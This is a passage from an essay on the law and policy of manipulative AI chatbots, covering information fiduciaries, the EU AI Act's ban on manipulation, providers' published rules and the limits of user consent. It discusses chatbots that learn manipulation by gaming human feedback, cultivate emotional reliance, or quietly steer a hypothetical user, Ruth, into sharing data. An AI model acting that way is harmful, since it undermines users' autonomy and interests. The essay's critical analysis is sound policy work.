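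*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) doubts that a duty of loyalty to users can work. Its main example is Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders. In a post introducing a symposium on the paper, Khan and Pozen argue that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, and that a company paid only by advertisers has little reason to put users first. They also point out that Facebook gives people access to a network, not expert advice, and doesn't need most of their data to provide it. They fear that a promise of loyalty would distract lawmakers from the companies' market power and business models.

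*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) argues that the conflict between duties to users and duties to shareholders is mostly illusory. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Courts also rarely punish directors for earning too little. Apart from takeover cases, the one well-known example is *Dodge v Ford* (1919), in which Henry Ford openly said that his company existed to do good and made money only incidentally. Firms such as Goldman Sachs already owe fiduciary duties to some customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

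Tuch seems right about the law. He concedes that strict duties could cut off some of companies' income, but replies that this may be a reason to want such duties. The economic objection is harder to answer, because a company that profits from disloyalty will be tempted whenever it is unlikely to get caught. Disloyalty is easy to hide in a chatbot because it may take the form of a slightly warmer reply.

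Khan and Pozen's other objection is weaker for chatbots than for Facebook. Ruth's chatbot gives her individual advice, and needs her work history to do it well. If she pays for a subscription, the provider also has some reason to please her, though what pleases her won't always serve her interests.

A duty of loyalty doesn't entirely remove the need for consent. A lawyer with a conflict of interest, for example, can often continue if the client gives informed consent. But if chatbot providers could obtain such waivers with a click, the duty would soon mean very little, so providers shouldn't be able to ask users to waive its core.

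For now, the idea of an "information fiduciary" is mainly a model for legislators. According to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, no court had identified one under the common law when that piece was written.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU has gone further and banned some manipulation outright. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that violates it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of the following are true:

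- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads someone to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to be.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only when there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, whatever technique the system uses.

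Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can count as purposefully manipulative if it learned manipulation in training, for example by gaming human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. That would plausibly cover a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained. But the guidelines don't treat loneliness as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits loneliness would therefore have to fall under the first ban to be prohibited.

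The harm threshold excludes most of what might happen to Ruth. If the chatbot spends the spring preparing her to share her email, she loses some privacy, but a regulator probably wouldn't call that significant harm. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI site, warns about personalisation that keeps people engaged in the company's interest. Article 5 covers such personalisation only when significant harm is likely. The Act's preamble does count harm that accumulates over time, which could help someone whose AI companion gradually talks her out of her savings.

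It would also be hard to prove what Ruth would otherwise have decided. A randomised experiment could show that a technique changes many people's decisions without showing that it changed hers. But the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might not need to prove that Ruth herself was affected.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains no exception for people who agreed. The preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, if it follows medical standards, and gives explicit consent as an example of those standards. Under the Commission's guidelines, consent also helps distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because people who know about an attempt to influence them can choose how to respond.

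The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission thinks it is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This suggests that a user's agreement alone wouldn't exempt a seriously harmful system from the ban, and that a beneficial system may be allowed without it. Someone could still reasonably object to a chatbot that secretly improved their habits.

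### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Providers also publish their own rules. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against their users' basic interests.

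Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn to write it. This test is sensible for code but less reliable for trust that the chatbot itself has built.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. In October 2025, it also added a section telling them to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Neither developers nor users can override this section, so a user can't permit her chatbot to discourage her from seeing friends.

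Both documents go well beyond what disclosure laws require. But they mostly govern how a model should behave, and they leave many questions open about what the company may do with stored conversations and which experiments it may run. Each company can also rewrite its own document, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

A company's published rules are useful even if Ruth never reads them, because outsiders such as journalists and regulators can test whether its public models break them. Susser's *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* similarly argues that privacy disclosures can be valuable even where consent isn't. But outsiders can't tell from a manipulative reply whether the company rewarded such replies in training or tried to prevent them.

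A published rule might legally bind the company. Solove says the US Federal Trade Commission began treating broken promises in privacy notices as deceptive trade practices, and the agency could try the same with a promise about manipulation. But Elvy cites several rulings that general statements of company policy aren't contracts, and a company can easily argue that it only promised to try, especially if the promise is vague.

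### When a competent adult agrees to the influence

A law that bars some influence even when Ruth has agreed to it may seem to protect her from herself. In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) helps show when this is true by distinguishing limits on how someone gives consent, such as a ban on fraud, from limits on what they can consent to, such as a ban on torture.

Paternalism can explain why consent to torture might be ineffective, because torture is almost never good for the victim. It can't easily explain why consent is invalid when someone hid a fact from the person consenting, but valid when that person carelessly missed it, since they are equally likely to choose badly either way. Hyams explains this through corrective justice, which concerns the gains and losses that result from violating people's rights. If I push you into a hole and you agree to pay me a million pounds for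 a rope, I can't hold you to the agreement, even though you may have been right to agree because it was your best way out.

The same reasoning applies if a provider wrongfully makes a user dependent on an AI companion and then asks for her data. A regulator can refuse to honour her agreement because the provider should not gain from its wrongdoing, without having to think she chose badly.

The remaining case is a competent adult who asks for the influence and whom nobody has wronged. People may want a chatbot to badger them about the gym, or to play a jealous lover in a story. A ban on every guilt-inducing sentence would prevent both, for little benefit. The narrower limit suggested earlier, on persuasion about a user's own permissions, would allow both.

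Influence over Ruth's ability to stop using an AI companion is different, because the law could reasonably refuse to recognise her consent to it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. Letting a companion weaken her will to leave is far less serious than slavery, but Ruth would still be giving up some of her later freedom. The law could also refuse to recognise her consent when other people bear the harm, as Solove proposes, since she can't consent on their behalf.

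Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI should be held to stricter standards than we usually apply to people. He counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under better conditions for judgement. This definition could cover influence that Ruth endorses in June only because it worked on her. But somebody has to decide what she would endorse under better conditions, and they may mistake their own preferences for hers.

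### Whether agreement is evidence of autonomy

*Situating Vulnerability*, the October 2026 governance framework discussed earlier, is the most sceptical of agreement. It holds that "surface consent", what a person outwardly accepts, is no evidence of autonomy. Its examples include gradual delegation to a chatbot and coercive relationships, in which someone may state a decision firmly because her partner has left her no other choice. The framework therefore looks at how a person reached a decision: whether she had real alternatives, decided for her own reasons, and could disagree.

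Agreement can be slight evidence against a user's autonomy if the users a chatbot strongly influences are more likely to agree than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot strongly influences 20% of its users, and that 90% of them agree to share their email, compared with 60% of everyone else. Of every 100 users, 18 influenced ones and 48 others agree, so influenced users make up about 27% of those who agree, compared with 20% of all users.

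Consent is evidence, but Ruth also exercises a right to decide when she says yes. Most people who say yes in this example aren't under strong influence. The framework's rule for situations of strong influence is never to treat agreement as authorisation. If providers applied it to everyone, it would take the decision away from these people too. The rule suits a chatbot that notices signs of coercion better than a provider asking an ordinary user about memory.

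The framework includes cautions about protecting everyone in the same way. If providers remove all warmth from their chatbots, people who benefit from it lose it, and some will move to products with fewer safeguards. Special rules for listed groups stigmatise their members and miss vulnerable people outside them. A person may also become vulnerable later, after a diagnosis or a lost job. Under the framework, the chatbot would respond to the situation and then let its assessment expire, instead of storing a label such as "vulnerable". That would protect Ruth during a bad week without letting the provider treat her as fragile for the rest of the year.

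### Why people still need a veto

The best reason to keep consent is that rules made by others can't fit everyone. Some people gladly let a company track their location for a discount. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants disagreed about which accurate inferences were worth having. One user wants a chatbot that remembers her illness so she doesn't have to explain it again, while another finds this intolerable. Neither preference is a mistake, so a regulator who required or banned memory would wrong one of them.

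Protection can also conflict with what a person wants at the time. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) includes a training exercise in which someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking and asks it to keep the conversation private. Trainees discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone anyway. An alert might protect the user, but people who expect one may stop telling the chatbot when they are in trouble.

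Non-domination is another reason to give Ruth a veto, even if the provider is perfectly loyal, because new owners or managers could judge her interests differently. Regulators can supervise the provider, but they have limited staff, and governments can weaken the rules. With a veto, Ruth can refuse to let the chatbot remember her father without having to persuade anyone that her refusal is wise.

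This argument supports a right to refuse more strongly than it supports letting consent permit anything. Providers usually profit from consent and have every reason to make it easy to give, so it should carry less weight when the provider helped produce it. Providers rarely gain from a refusal to share data, so there is less reason to suspect that they engineered one. The law can therefore give full effect to Ruth's refusal even if it treats her consent as doubtful. Limits on the provider also make the right to refuse more useful, since they can stop the provider from punishing people who use it.

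### Which safeguard suits which problem

The other safeguards give uneven cover to the four matters that plausibly need Ruth's consent.

| What the provider does | Solove's duties, including loyalty | Article 5 | Providers' published rules | Ruth's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores or infers personal facts | Can bar unexpected, disloyal or risky uses | Rarely applies | Say little about the company's own use of data | Needed, because preferences differ |
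| Experiments on her | Can bar tests against her interests | Applies only to seriously harmful manipulation | Say little about the company's tests | Needed |
| Influences her in ways that would otherwise be wrongful | Cover it, but breaches are hard to prove | Applies above the harm threshold | Cover it, but the company can change them | Works best for influence she requests |
| Leads her into emotional reliance | Can bar designs that exploit attachment | Applies only when serious harm is likely | Cover some of it | Weak once she is attached |

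Consent is most useful for personal facts, because Ruth can make a fairly definite choice about them and the right choice depends on her. It is least useful for emotional reliance, because by the time she understands what she has agreed to, she may not want to refuse. For emotional reliance, most of her protection needs to come from duties that apply to the provider when it designs the product.

The biggest gap in protection is for experiments. In medicine, an ethics board reviews a study before anyone asks a patient to join, so patients don't have to detect a dangerous design themselves. US rules on such review mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates, so a company testing its own chatbot will often fall outside them. An independent board could reject a test of whether a warmer manner keeps lonely people talking longer, or require the company to stop it at the first signs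 of harm. Ruth would then only have to decide whether to join a study that someone with no stake in the result had already found acceptable.
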